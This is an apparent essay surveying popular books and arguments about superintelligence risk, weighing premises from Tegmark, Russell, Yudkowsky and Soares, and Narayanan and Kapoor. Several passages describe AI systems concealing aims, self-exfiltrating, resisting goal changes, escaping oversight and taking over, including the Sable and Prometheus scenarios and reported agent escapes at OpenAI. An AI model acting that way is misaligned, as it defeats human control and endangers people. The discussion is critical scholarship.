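Tegmark wrote a far more accessible book. Its central idea is a history of life in three stages, which also appears in *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an extract published in Scientific American. He defines life as any process that can retain its complexity and replicate, and he compares living things to computers, with bodies as hardware and skills and knowledge as software.

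In Life 1.0, evolution produces both the hardware and the software. A bacterium swims towards sugar because its DNA contains that rule, and it can never learn a different one. In humans, who are Life 2.0, evolution still produces the body, but we acquire most of our software by learning. Tegmark estimates that a person's synapses, the connections between brain cells, store about 100 terabytes of information, against roughly one gigabyte in their DNA. Nobody could be born speaking perfect English, because the DNA has no room for it. Learning is also faster than evolution. Bacteria take many generations to evolve resistance to an antibiotic, while a girl who discovers she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once. Life 3.0 will design its hardware as well. Tegmark concedes that the boundaries are fuzzy, and suggests 1.1 for mice and 2.1 for today's humans, who can already get artificial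 knees and pacemakers.

The first of these stages, Life 1.0, appeared about 4 billion years ago, and Life 2.0 about 100,000 years ago. According to Tegmark, many researchers think Life 3.0 may arrive in the coming century, "perhaps even during our lifetime". He hopes Life 3.0 will enable the universe to "wake up fully", nearly the phrase Kurzweil used for his last epoch.

In the critical review *Prometheus Wired*, Impett traces the idea of life as an information-processing system to the cybernetics of the late 1940s, which grew out of wartime research on radar and weapons. He objects that Tegmark bases his stages of life on a complete separation of hardware and software, an idea taken from modern computers. The objection is fair for brains, where learning physically changes the synapses. It weakens the forecast less, because a machine that can redesign itself would matter whatever we called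 its parts. But numbering the stages like software releases makes the third seem like the expected next step.

The book begins with a fictional story about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company. The team has built an AI called Prometheus that is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but much faster. They start it at 9 a.m. on a Friday. By ten it has redesigned itself, and by nightfall the tenth version is ready to earn money. They put it to work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks such as transcribing recordings. Every dollar they spend on rented computers brings in more than two, usually within eight hours. Money that doubles every eight hours grows eightfold in a day, so they soon run out of tasks.

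Computer games would pay better, but a security specialist on the team objects that a game needs full access to the player's machine, and Prometheus could use one to escape. They settle on animated films, which earn over $100 million a day after three months. Prometheus then invents better batteries, drugs and robots, which the Omegas sell through companies that appear unconnected. The Omegas also launch free news channels to win the public's trust, and about two years after starting Prometheus they begin using the channels to change people's views. Parties with Omega-approved slogans win election after election. The Humanitarian Alliance, a non-governmental organisation that the Omegas' companies support, gradually takes over the work of governments, and by the end a single power runs the planet.

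In this version, a small group called the Omegas takes over the world with Prometheus, a machine that always obeys them, and most voters think their lives are improving. Tegmark asks readers whether they would want this to happen, which is harder to answer than whether they want to die. In another version, in chapter 4, Prometheus escapes. Both plots require a machine that improves enormously within hours, and the Omegas must also have no serious competitor and keep their secret for years. The tale works better as a question about who should control such a machine than as a forecast.

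Chapter 5 describes twelve possible futures, which Conn (2017) summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation Tegmark leads. In nine, at least some people survive. They might live alongside superintelligences under secure property rights (Libertarian Utopia), or abolish property and share a guaranteed income with cyborgs and uploaded minds (Egalitarian Utopia). An AI might run society openly and strictly (Benevolent Dictator), help people so discreetly that many doubt it exists (Protector God), or do little except stop anyone from building another superintelligence (Gatekeeper). People might confine an AI and use it to make themselves rich (Enslaved God), or an AI might keep a few people like zoo animals (Zookeeper). A surveillance state might ban the research (1984), or humanity might return to an Amish-like life (Reversion). In the other three,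 humanity dies out. Machines get rid of us (Conquerors), replace us so gracefully that we regard them as our children (Descendants), or never exist because we have already destroyed ourselves by other means (Self-destruction).

Extinction therefore occurs in only a minority of the twelve endings, and in one of those AI has nothing to do with it. All twelve include a turning point, and none has AI becoming one more important technology, like electricity, that countries adopt unevenly and argue about for a century. *Publishers Weekly* noticed another difficulty, that Tegmark urges research on controlling superintelligent machines while admitting that control may be almost impossible.

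The prelude ends with the plainest statement of the fourth feature of the civilisational story: "it's a tale for us to write." Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, asked readers which future they preferred and published the answers of the first 14,866 people. They had volunteered, many presumably after hearing about the book, so their answers are a poor guide to what the public wants. The hardcover spent two weeks on the general *New York Times* bestseller list, and Barack Obama named the book among his favourites of 2018.

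### Russell and Ord

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) for general readers but addressed its main proposal to other AI researchers. He had urged them in his 2014 reply on Edge to build intelligence that demonstrably serves human values, and the book explains how they might start. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. It should begin uncertain about what those are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wanting to is evidence that it has misunderstood them. In Russell's story, the turning point comes when AI research succeeds. He gives his readers a smaller part than Tegmark does, because he thinks the researchers have to change course.

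The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord returned to the story of the whole species in *The Precipice* (2020). He compares humanity to an adolescent who has become strong before becoming wise, and dates the dangerous period from the first atomic test in July 1945. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI that does not share human values at one in ten, more than all the other causes combined. Ord describes the figures as rough judgements, and nobody has the data to make them firmer. But they gave readers and critics specific numbers to cite or dispute, which earlier versions of the story had lacked.

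### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Tegmark thanks Nate Soares, now the president of MIRI, for comments on his drafts. In September 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tegmark called it "the most important book of the decade", and the British publisher quotes him in its description of the book.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (MIRI 2025). Their argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions or trillions of numbers until a system performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it will have. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training rewards systems that pursue goals effectively, so a very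 capable system will have goals, and these will almost certainly differ from the ones its makers intended. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, it would use energy and raw materials that people also need, and it would get them because it could out-plan humanity. They conclude that governments must stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, and they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

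Chapters 7 to 9 tell a story of how it might happen. A company called Galvanic sets its new model, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable develops aims of its own, conceals them and copies itself onto computers outside the company. It acquires money and human helpers, and arranges the release of a virus that causes cancer. The survivors rely on AI to find treatments and replace the workers they have lost, so they build the computers and robots that Sable needs, and eventually Sable no longer needs people. The plot shares a lot with the Omega Team's, including the secrecy, the money-making and the unwitting employees, but here the machine carries out the plan for itself rather than for its owners.

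The most searching review, *More Was Possible*, is by Collier, who also worries about superintelligence. She complains that Yudkowsky and Soares barely explain why AI should leap from below human ability to far above it. She thinks they need this leap, because without it people could learn from the mistakes of weaker systems before the dangerous one arrives. Yudkowsky replied that his argument does not depend on it. But he and Soares insist in the book that humanity gets only one real attempt, which is hard to defend if each generation of machines closely resembles the last. Collier also notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusions before 2008, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. She asks why the book spends a chapter on the fact that nobody designs modern AI in detail if it makes no difference how people build the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book for newcomers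 to the subject, who would not learn from it that most safety researchers disagree with them about the leap.

Other reviewers were divided, and several enjoyed the book without believing it. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* found it "extremely readable" but "fatally flawed". Ian Leslie wrote in *The Observer* that it was "a lot of fun", but doubted that such a machine was coming soon or would wipe out humanity if it did. Tom Whipple, the science editor of *The Times*, compared it to a thriller and found its claims credible. Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that the authors were sincere but wrong, and had made no scientific case. Steven Levy of *Wired* thought the scenarios too bizarre to be true, but admitted he couldn't be sure.

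*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* entered the *New York Times* lists at number 7 for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The lists rank books against each other each week and don't give sales figures. Organised effort can also raise a book's rank. Soares told supporters in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that advance orders count towards first-week sales. MIRI reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

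Many more people probably heard the argument in interviews, which MIRI says had millions of views, than read the book. Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio endorsed the book, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. MIRI also says that members of Congress found the book valuable, but it says so in an appeal for donations. None of this shows whether readers changed their minds, which Harvard researchers have examined separately.

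In a post marking the anniversary of the book's publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reported that AI agents had got loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet in the spring, and that by July they were breaking into other companies' systems. These incidents support the book's claim that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence for its claim about extinction, which requires a machine that people cannot stop.

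### Who decides, and books without a species-level plot

All these works are about humanity, though Wiener and Joy also write a good deal about particular machines and industries. The other three features vary more.

| Work | Timescale | Turning point | What is left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1950 and 1960 | Two industrial revolutions | No single moment | What purposes to give machines |
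| Good, 1965 | The twentieth century | The first ultraintelligent machine | How to keep it docile |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | The evolution of life | Robots as able as people | Whether to join them |
| Vinge, 1993 | The whole human era | The singularity | The conditions in which it begins |
| Joy, 2000 | From the atomic bomb onwards | Technologies that copy themselves | Which research to abandon |
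| *Our Final Century*, 2003 | One century in Earth's history | Several dangers at once | What precautions to take |
| *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005 | The life of the universe | The singularity, in 2045 | Very little |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Humanity's future in space | The first superintelligence | How to control it in advance |
| *Life 3.0*, 2017 | 13.8 billion years and beyond | Life that redesigns itself | Which future to aim for |
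| *Human Compatible*, 2019 | The history of civilisation | Success in AI research | How to redesign the field |
| *The Precipice*, 2020 | Humanity's past and its possible future | The period since 1945 | Whether to make humanity safe |
| *If Anyone Builds It*, 2025 | The existence of the species | The first superintelligence | Whether to let anyone build it |

The last column changes most over time. Good wrote for people who might build the machine. Bostrom and Russell still left most of the work to researchers, while Yudkowsky and Soares want voters and governments to overrule them. The plot has changed little since 1965, but more of its readers now have something to do. Publishers still find the form attractive. Penguin Random House has taken advance orders for *Smarter Than Us*, by Geoffrey Hinton and Barss, in which Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, explains why machines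 may soon surpass us and what we can still do.

Some popular books about AI describe harm already done to particular groups, rather than the future of humanity as a whole. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked for a hedge fund, wrote the bestseller *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) about scoring systems that people cannot inspect or challenge. One of her cases is a Washington teacher whom parents and colleagues admired but the city fired because of an algorithm's score. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble describes searching Google for "black girls" and getting pornography. Helping these groups does not require settling the fate of the species, since a school district can drop a scoring system and a company can fix its search results.

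Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) only partly fits this kind of story. She visits a lithium mine in Nevada and follows the minerals, energy, labour and data that AI companies take from all over the world. She also contrasts the immense time minerals take to form with the few years a device lasts. The book therefore has a planetary subject and a geological timescale. But no single event in it decides everything, and it doesn't treat humanity as one character, because it distinguishes the people who own the mines from those who work in them.

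## The arguments inside the story: aliens, gorillas, Midas and the atom

Nobody has met a superintelligence, so writers addressing general readers compare it to something easier to picture, such as an alien visit or the atomic bomb. Just after Donald Trump urged the United Nations to call the most advanced AI "super intelligence", Sinha (2026) argued in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that the language of AI misdirects public concern and derails policy. Metaphors can mislead, but the main comparisons in the AI story also contain arguments, and writing out their premises shows which ones are doubtful.

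### A message from an alien civilisation

In a 2014 newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek imagined a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. We would hardly just reply "OK, call us when you get here", but they thought the world was treating AI in roughly this way, with little serious research on the risks outside a few non-profit institutes. The institutes they named included Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute.

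1. Something more intelligent than people may arrive within a few decades.
2. Its arrival could be the best or the worst event in human history.
3. Work beforehand could improve the odds.
4. Hardly anyone is doing that work.
5. So more people should start now.

The first premise is weaker for AI than for the aliens, who have told us they are coming. The only support for it in the article is that no law of physics rules out arrangements of matter that compute better than a brain. That makes superhuman AI possible, but it could still be centuries away. Lanier complained later that year that people can't conclude they will arrive soon just because they are accelerating, since they also need to know how far they have to go. Hawking and his co-authors could reply that a modest chance of an enormous loss justifies some spending. Their premise also seems less fanciful now than it did in 2014, when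 their examples of recent progress included Siri and a computer that had won a television quiz.

Aliens would come with their own purposes, and nobody on Earth would be to blame for them, whereas AI is built by companies that could build it differently or not at all. In Entman's terms, the alien frame includes a problem and a remedy but no cause, which is convenient for the companies. This objection doesn't defeat the argument, because preparation is more likely to work if people are building the thing themselves.

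In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to doubt the third premise. At the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, they write, it would have been useful to imagine an industrial society but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people constantly wish their predecessors had acted sooner, for example on antibiotic resistance and the housing shortage. People could already measure those problems, so the examples are a weak guide to preparing for a machine nobody has built. But some preparation, such as training researchers and letting inspectors into laboratories, would help with many kinds of dangerous AI.

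The fourth premise is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not alarmists, wrote in 2025 that technical safety research had produced "a great abundance of ideas".

The remaining argument still supports taking precautions against disaster. How far they should go, from paying a few hundred researchers to halting the whole industry, depends on how likely the disaster is, and the alien analogy doesn't help estimate that.

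### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell used a story about physicists to answer doubts about timing in "Of Myths and Moonshine", his 2014 reply to Lanier on Edge. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that an atom absorbs releases two more. Rodney Brooks had been thinking about AI in terms of centuries, and Russell replied that experts sometimes call something impossible only hours before someone has the idea that proves them wrong.

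1. Leading experts have sometimes dismissed a technology shortly before somebody found the way to it.
2. At the time, nobody could reliably tell those dismissals from the correct ones.
3. Some leading experts dismiss the danger from superintelligence.
4. So their dismissal alone is a poor reason to do nothing.

"Hours" makes the turnaround look faster than it was, because it covers only the time until Szilard had his idea. He recalled, in a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, that he didn't yet see how to find a suitable element or what experiments he would need. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, Szilard demonstrated it in uranium the following March, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. The idea came within a day of the dismissal, but the weapon took almost twelve more years, which is still far less than centuries.

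Rutherford may not have been wrong. In another version of his speech, he dismissed the prospect of producing atomic power "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", and nobody could have produced it with the means and knowledge of the time. Experts are often right about the limits of today's methods, but listeners often mistake their descriptions for forecasts.

The second premise needs care, because people retell this story for how it turned out. They rarely write about the physicists who correctly dismissed perpetual motion. Russell conceded that the history doesn't prove AI will end the world, and his conclusion is modest enough to survive this objection. But it would be a mistake to treat an expert's scorn as a sign that the breakthrough is near.

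Yudkowsky and Soares continue the story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi what he thought of chain reactions, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, which he put at 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if we may die of it. This exchange is the best part of the atomic comparison because it shows that two people can agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to worry.

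Szilard's story supports early concern better than it supports any particular early action. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked the historian how Szilard had expected a patent on the chain reaction to help, since a patent usually makes an invention public. Szilard assigned it to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret, but chemists in Berlin discovered fission anyway. In 1939 Szilard, who had been the first to worry about atomic weapons, helped start the race to build them by helping to write the letter from Albert Einstein that encouraged the American government to look into them.

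Szilard had an advantage over anyone forecasting superintelligence because he knew finding an element that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs would settle the matter. AI researchers have no comparable quantity to measure.

### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible*, Russell points out that the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to humans, and that the gorillas' survival now depends on us. He uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could stay in charge of machines more intelligent than themselves.

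1. Humans control what happens to gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
2. People may build machines that surpass humans as clearly as humans surpass gorillas.
3. The more intelligent side generally ends up in control.
4. So people who build such machines may lose control of their own future.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that humans get it largely from tools. A hundred thousand years ago, people had brains much like ours but could not have decided the fate of every gorilla on Earth. On this view, AI is another tool that makes people more powerful. The obvious reply is that a machine trained on most of what humans have written starts with our accumulated knowledge and could use our tools too. The first premise is therefore true only of intelligence combined with knowledge and some means of acting. Unlike gorillas,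 who had no say in whether humans got those things, people decide which tools to connect to an AI system.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the second premise, arguing that intelligence is too poorly defined to compare species on a single scale and that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. The AI Futures Project responds by citing a joke paper from 2017, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person depends on whether we measure length or weight, but a jumbo jet is larger by any sensible measure. The joke works because a vague concept can still have clear cases. But people have already built jumbo jets, and the joke doesn't show that anyone can build a machine that is clearly superintelligent.

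Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is easier to test. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits performance on both tasks, and that good human teams are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project replied that an observer in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, whom amateur "superforecasters" later beat. In July, Narayanan (2026) acknowledged in *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI was advancing very rapidly in programming and AI research. This progress doesn't refute the prediction, because programmers can quickly check whether code works, whereas forecasters can't rerun an election. But it is a reason not to base a case for safety on a list of things machines will never do.

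The third premise generalises from one case and has obvious exceptions. Viruses kill people, and babies get adults to do almost anything. Humans also endanger gorillas because they want farmland, timber and meat, not simply because they are clever. The gorilla problem shows what a more intelligent species could do to a weaker one, but it gives no reason to think a machine would want anything.

### King Midas

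Russell finds the reason in the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, so his food turned to gold too. Russell makes the same point about genies in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes: "our third wish is always to undo the first two wishes."

1. People who want a powerful machine to do something have to give it a goal.
2. They can't specify everything that matters to them.
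3. A machine that pursues the goal well will sacrifice whatever they left out.
4. If the machine is capable enough, they may be unable to correct it.
5. So a machine could do enormous harm by doing its job properly.

Engineers run into the second premise all the time. A self-driving car programmed to put safety above everything drives slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (Quanta Magazine, 2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh said she had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The car was following its programming, which was to avoid moving objects.

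Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* raises the objection that there is no single set of human values to specify. Russell replied that nobody he knows of in the field wants to put one into a machine, and that trying would be a dangerous folly. The objection strengthens the second premise, because if people want incompatible things, a wish that suits all of them is even harder to write.

A better objection is that modern AI systems, unlike genies, learn from a huge number of examples, and any good chatbot can explain what Midas really wanted. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has said she doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. The reply is that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. People know that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, and they use contraception anyway. This reply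 is sound, but it replaces the worry about badly worded wishes with a newer one, that training gives a machine aims its makers never put into words. The Midas story isn't evidence of how often that happens.

Most bad instructions also do limited damage. A car stops for a plastic bag and annoys other drivers, and an engineer changes the software. This is good evidence that goals misfire, but not that the misfire will be irreversible. For the harm to be enormous, the fourth premise has to be true as well. In Ovid's version, Midas begs for mercy and the god Bacchus lets him wash the gift away in a river. Russell prefers an ending in which the king can't take back his wish and starves. The story alone can't show whether a bad instruction to a machine could be taken back. For that, Russell needs the separate argument that Muehlhauser put to Kevin Kelly on Edge, that a machine has a reason to resist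 any change to its current goals.

### The last invention

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines could improve rapidly. If they improve quickly enough, people may have no time to notice a badly chosen goal and correct it.

1. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, as at everything else intellectual.
2. So each generation of machines could design a better one.
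3. So machine intelligence would soon leave ours far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again.

The first two steps follow almost from the definition. The word "soon" is harder to justify, because each improvement might be more difficult than the last, or require things that thinking can't supply, such as electricity, factories and the results of slow experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor add that more research doesn't always mean more new ideas. The number of AI papers was doubling in under two years, but a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in crowded fields.

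The AI Futures Project does not expect a sudden jump either. Its forecasters compare progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one beside it. They also doubt that machines must learn slowly. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so machines have room to learn more from less experience.

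One objection to Good's argument has weakened. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself as Good described. Ten months later Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that people should take the possibility seriously, although he was not very worried about it. The objection about factories and experiments remains stronger because it doesn't depend on limits to what AI can do.

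"Last" has also changed its meaning. Good meant that people would have no more inventing to do. When Hawking and colleagues wrote that the creation of AI might be the last event in human history, they meant that human history might end. Good's reasoning supports the first claim much better than the second, which also requires a machine that people can't control.

### Could people step in?

Many critics accept that a superintelligence would be dangerous but expect people to prevent the danger. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct two arguments of this kind from articles and interviews, as well as the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and reject all three. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group isn't neutral, but it sets out the premises clearly enough for readers to judge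 for themselves.

They call the first of the two the argument from human frailty. In short, it runs:

1. AI threatens humanity's existence only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious.
2. So we can reduce the danger by curbing those failings.
3. We have good reasons to curb them anyway.
4. So we don't need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues offer a counterexample to the first premise. Several groups of researchers might each work carefully and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A defender can answer that combining them without enough thought is also a human failing. By that standard, though, every technological disaster is a human failing, and the premise is true but useless. To make it useful, somebody has to work out which failings matter most for AI, and that may require studying the scenarios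 we should neglect, according to the argument.

This is a good reply, but their others are weaker. They write that humanity probably gets only one chance with superintelligence, which is the premise of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Collier disputed. They also point out that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so radically about the risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. That is a bad sign for any plan that depends on human judgement, including plans to stop a superintelligence. They do accept that many serious risks from AI come from familiar human weaknesses.

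The checkpoints argument is that people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence before it could destroy them. Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is "straightforward: don't build one." Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, much as people need plants for oxygen. They said it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that people could change course many times before they built one. Eric Schmidt, who then chaired Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to kill them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

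Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints would fail, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, manipulate people and hide copies of itself. But they get most of this from the definition of superintelligence, since anything that plans and persuades far better than every human will probably get past human guards. Richards could reasonably respond with Collier's point that people may learn from weaker machines first. The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Nobody stopped OpenAI's escaped agents before they broke into other companies' systems, but the agents came nowhere near taking over, and people now know what to look for.

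Swoboda and colleagues agree that "Don't build one" is the more promising checkpoint. But it requires people to recognise a dangerous system before they finish it, and to persuade everyone else not to build it. AI developers have often failed to predict what their systems would be able to do. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. That was a single refusal, when the danger was mostly theoretical, and laboratories might behave differently after a serious accident. Still, Pinker's remedy, which Yudkowsky and Soares also want, is much less straightforward than he suggests.

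### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the civilisational story itself. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but were not treated as a separate species. They mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and think controlling it requires neither drastic policies nor a scientific breakthrough. Their rival analogy deserves the same scrutiny as the others.

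1. Steam and electricity took decades to transform the economy, because people had to reorganise their work around them.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology of the same kind.
3. Its benefits and harms arise when people use it, not when somebody invents it.
4. So its effects will arrive over decades, and people will have time to shape them.

The historical evidence for slow adoption is strong. An IMF (2025) article on industrial revolutions cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam made little difference to British productivity until after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. Workers had to move into factories first, and electricity later required companies to redesign their production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction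 to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

The AI Futures Project disputes the second premise. It argues that people can use a chatbot without rebuilding a factory, and it expects the boldest users, rather than cautious hospitals, to set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two sides disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now, which is a reason to doubt their forecasts.

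Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish access from use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. They concede that there is a good reason AI feels faster than earlier technologies. In the 1990s people had years to get used to the idea of the internet before they could afford it, but a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it. In November, Vinsel (2026) was still telling historians in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

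Even if Vinsel is right, slow adoption protects people only if the third premise is true. The analogy with electricity is most vulnerable on this point. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the important early users are the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces. A laboratory that uses AI to build better AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals or farmers to adopt it. The damage done by the agents at OpenAI didn't depend on customers adopting them either. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, adds that a gradual start doesn't make a technology normal, since the effects might speed up later.

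Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a machine pursues goals its makers didn't intend, a speculative risk because research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project compares this reasoning to that of some people in early March 2020, who dismissed the coronavirus because no one had shown that it would spread everywhere. The comparison is a fair warning against waiting for certainty, but superintelligence, unlike a pandemic, has no precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would worsen ordinary problems such as inequality. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening institutions to cope with harms nobody predicted.

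The label "normal technology" has also drawn criticism. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, admires it as a catchphrase but expects people to misinterpret it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects that a world in which machines could replace people in much of human endeavour would not be normal in any ordinary sense. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, treats "normal" as a rhetorical choice too, and rejects it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, but they chose "normal" to challenge the belief that AI is exceptional.

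They and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly about whether better AI can get around the slow parts of the process. In September 2025 they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan had included this exception in his main claim, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past such as self-improvement. That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, and listed the prospects of self-improvement first among the subjects people need evidence on.

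## How the concern left the research community in 2014 and 2015

Most of the arguments for worrying about superintelligence were old by the time general readers heard much about them. I. J. Good published his in 1965, and for years before 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom wrote mainly for blog readers and philosophers. Between the spring of 2014 and early 2015, the idea that AI might end the human race became a common news story, although no AI disaster had happened. A theory from the 1980s about how societies respond to danger helps to explain the change.

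### How a warning grows as people pass it on

In 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released some radioactivity. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues wrote in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) that it would probably kill nobody, yet it devastated the company that ran the plant, led to stricter rules and turned many people against nuclear power. The same public took little interest in smoking or radon gas in homes. Kasperson and colleagues wanted one theory to cover both cases. They called a strengthened public response to a danger amplification and a weakened one attenuation.

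The process begins with a signal, which is information about a danger, usually from an event such as an accident or the discovery of pollution. The signal reaches what Kasperson and colleagues call stations, which are the scientists who assess the risk, journalists, campaign groups, public agencies and groups of friends. People at each station select part of what they hear, interpret it, add a judgement and send on a new message. Four things tend to strengthen the message: the volume of information, open disagreement about it, drama, and symbols such as the mushroom cloud. Volume can do this whether or not the information is accurate, and disagreement can do it because people who watch experts argue start to doubt that anybody understands the danger. Kasperson and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

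The public then responds, partly based on what people think the event means for the future. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause more lasting alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because everyone understands trains, while the small accident suggests that worse is coming. These responses have secondary effects, such as lost sales, political pressure and new regulation, and other people react to those. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than a quarter.

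A fear can be amplified, in the sense used here, without being exaggerated. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a true risk which society then distorts, and they think public alarm sometimes corrects expert estimates that were too narrow. So evidence that scientists amplified the fear of AI does not show whether AI is dangerous.

AI is also an odd case for the theory because in 2014 some of the experts were raising the alarm, and there was no event. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, still described events that experts consider minor and the public does not. The 1988 paper leaves room for a case like AI, since its examples of powerful signals include a report that chemicals are destroying the ozone layer and officials resigning on grounds of conscience. But the evidence for the theory comes mainly from hazards that already exist. One early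 test, *Social amplification of risk*, used a database of 128 actual hazard events.

### Russell, a film and four institutes

Stuart Russell began to speak publicly about the problem in 2013, including on a panel at a leading AI conference, but he persuaded few of his colleagues. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on huge amounts of data, had taken off in 2012 after a striking result in image recognition. Its best-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, played down the danger, and some people in machine learning dismissed Russell as a specialist in older methods.

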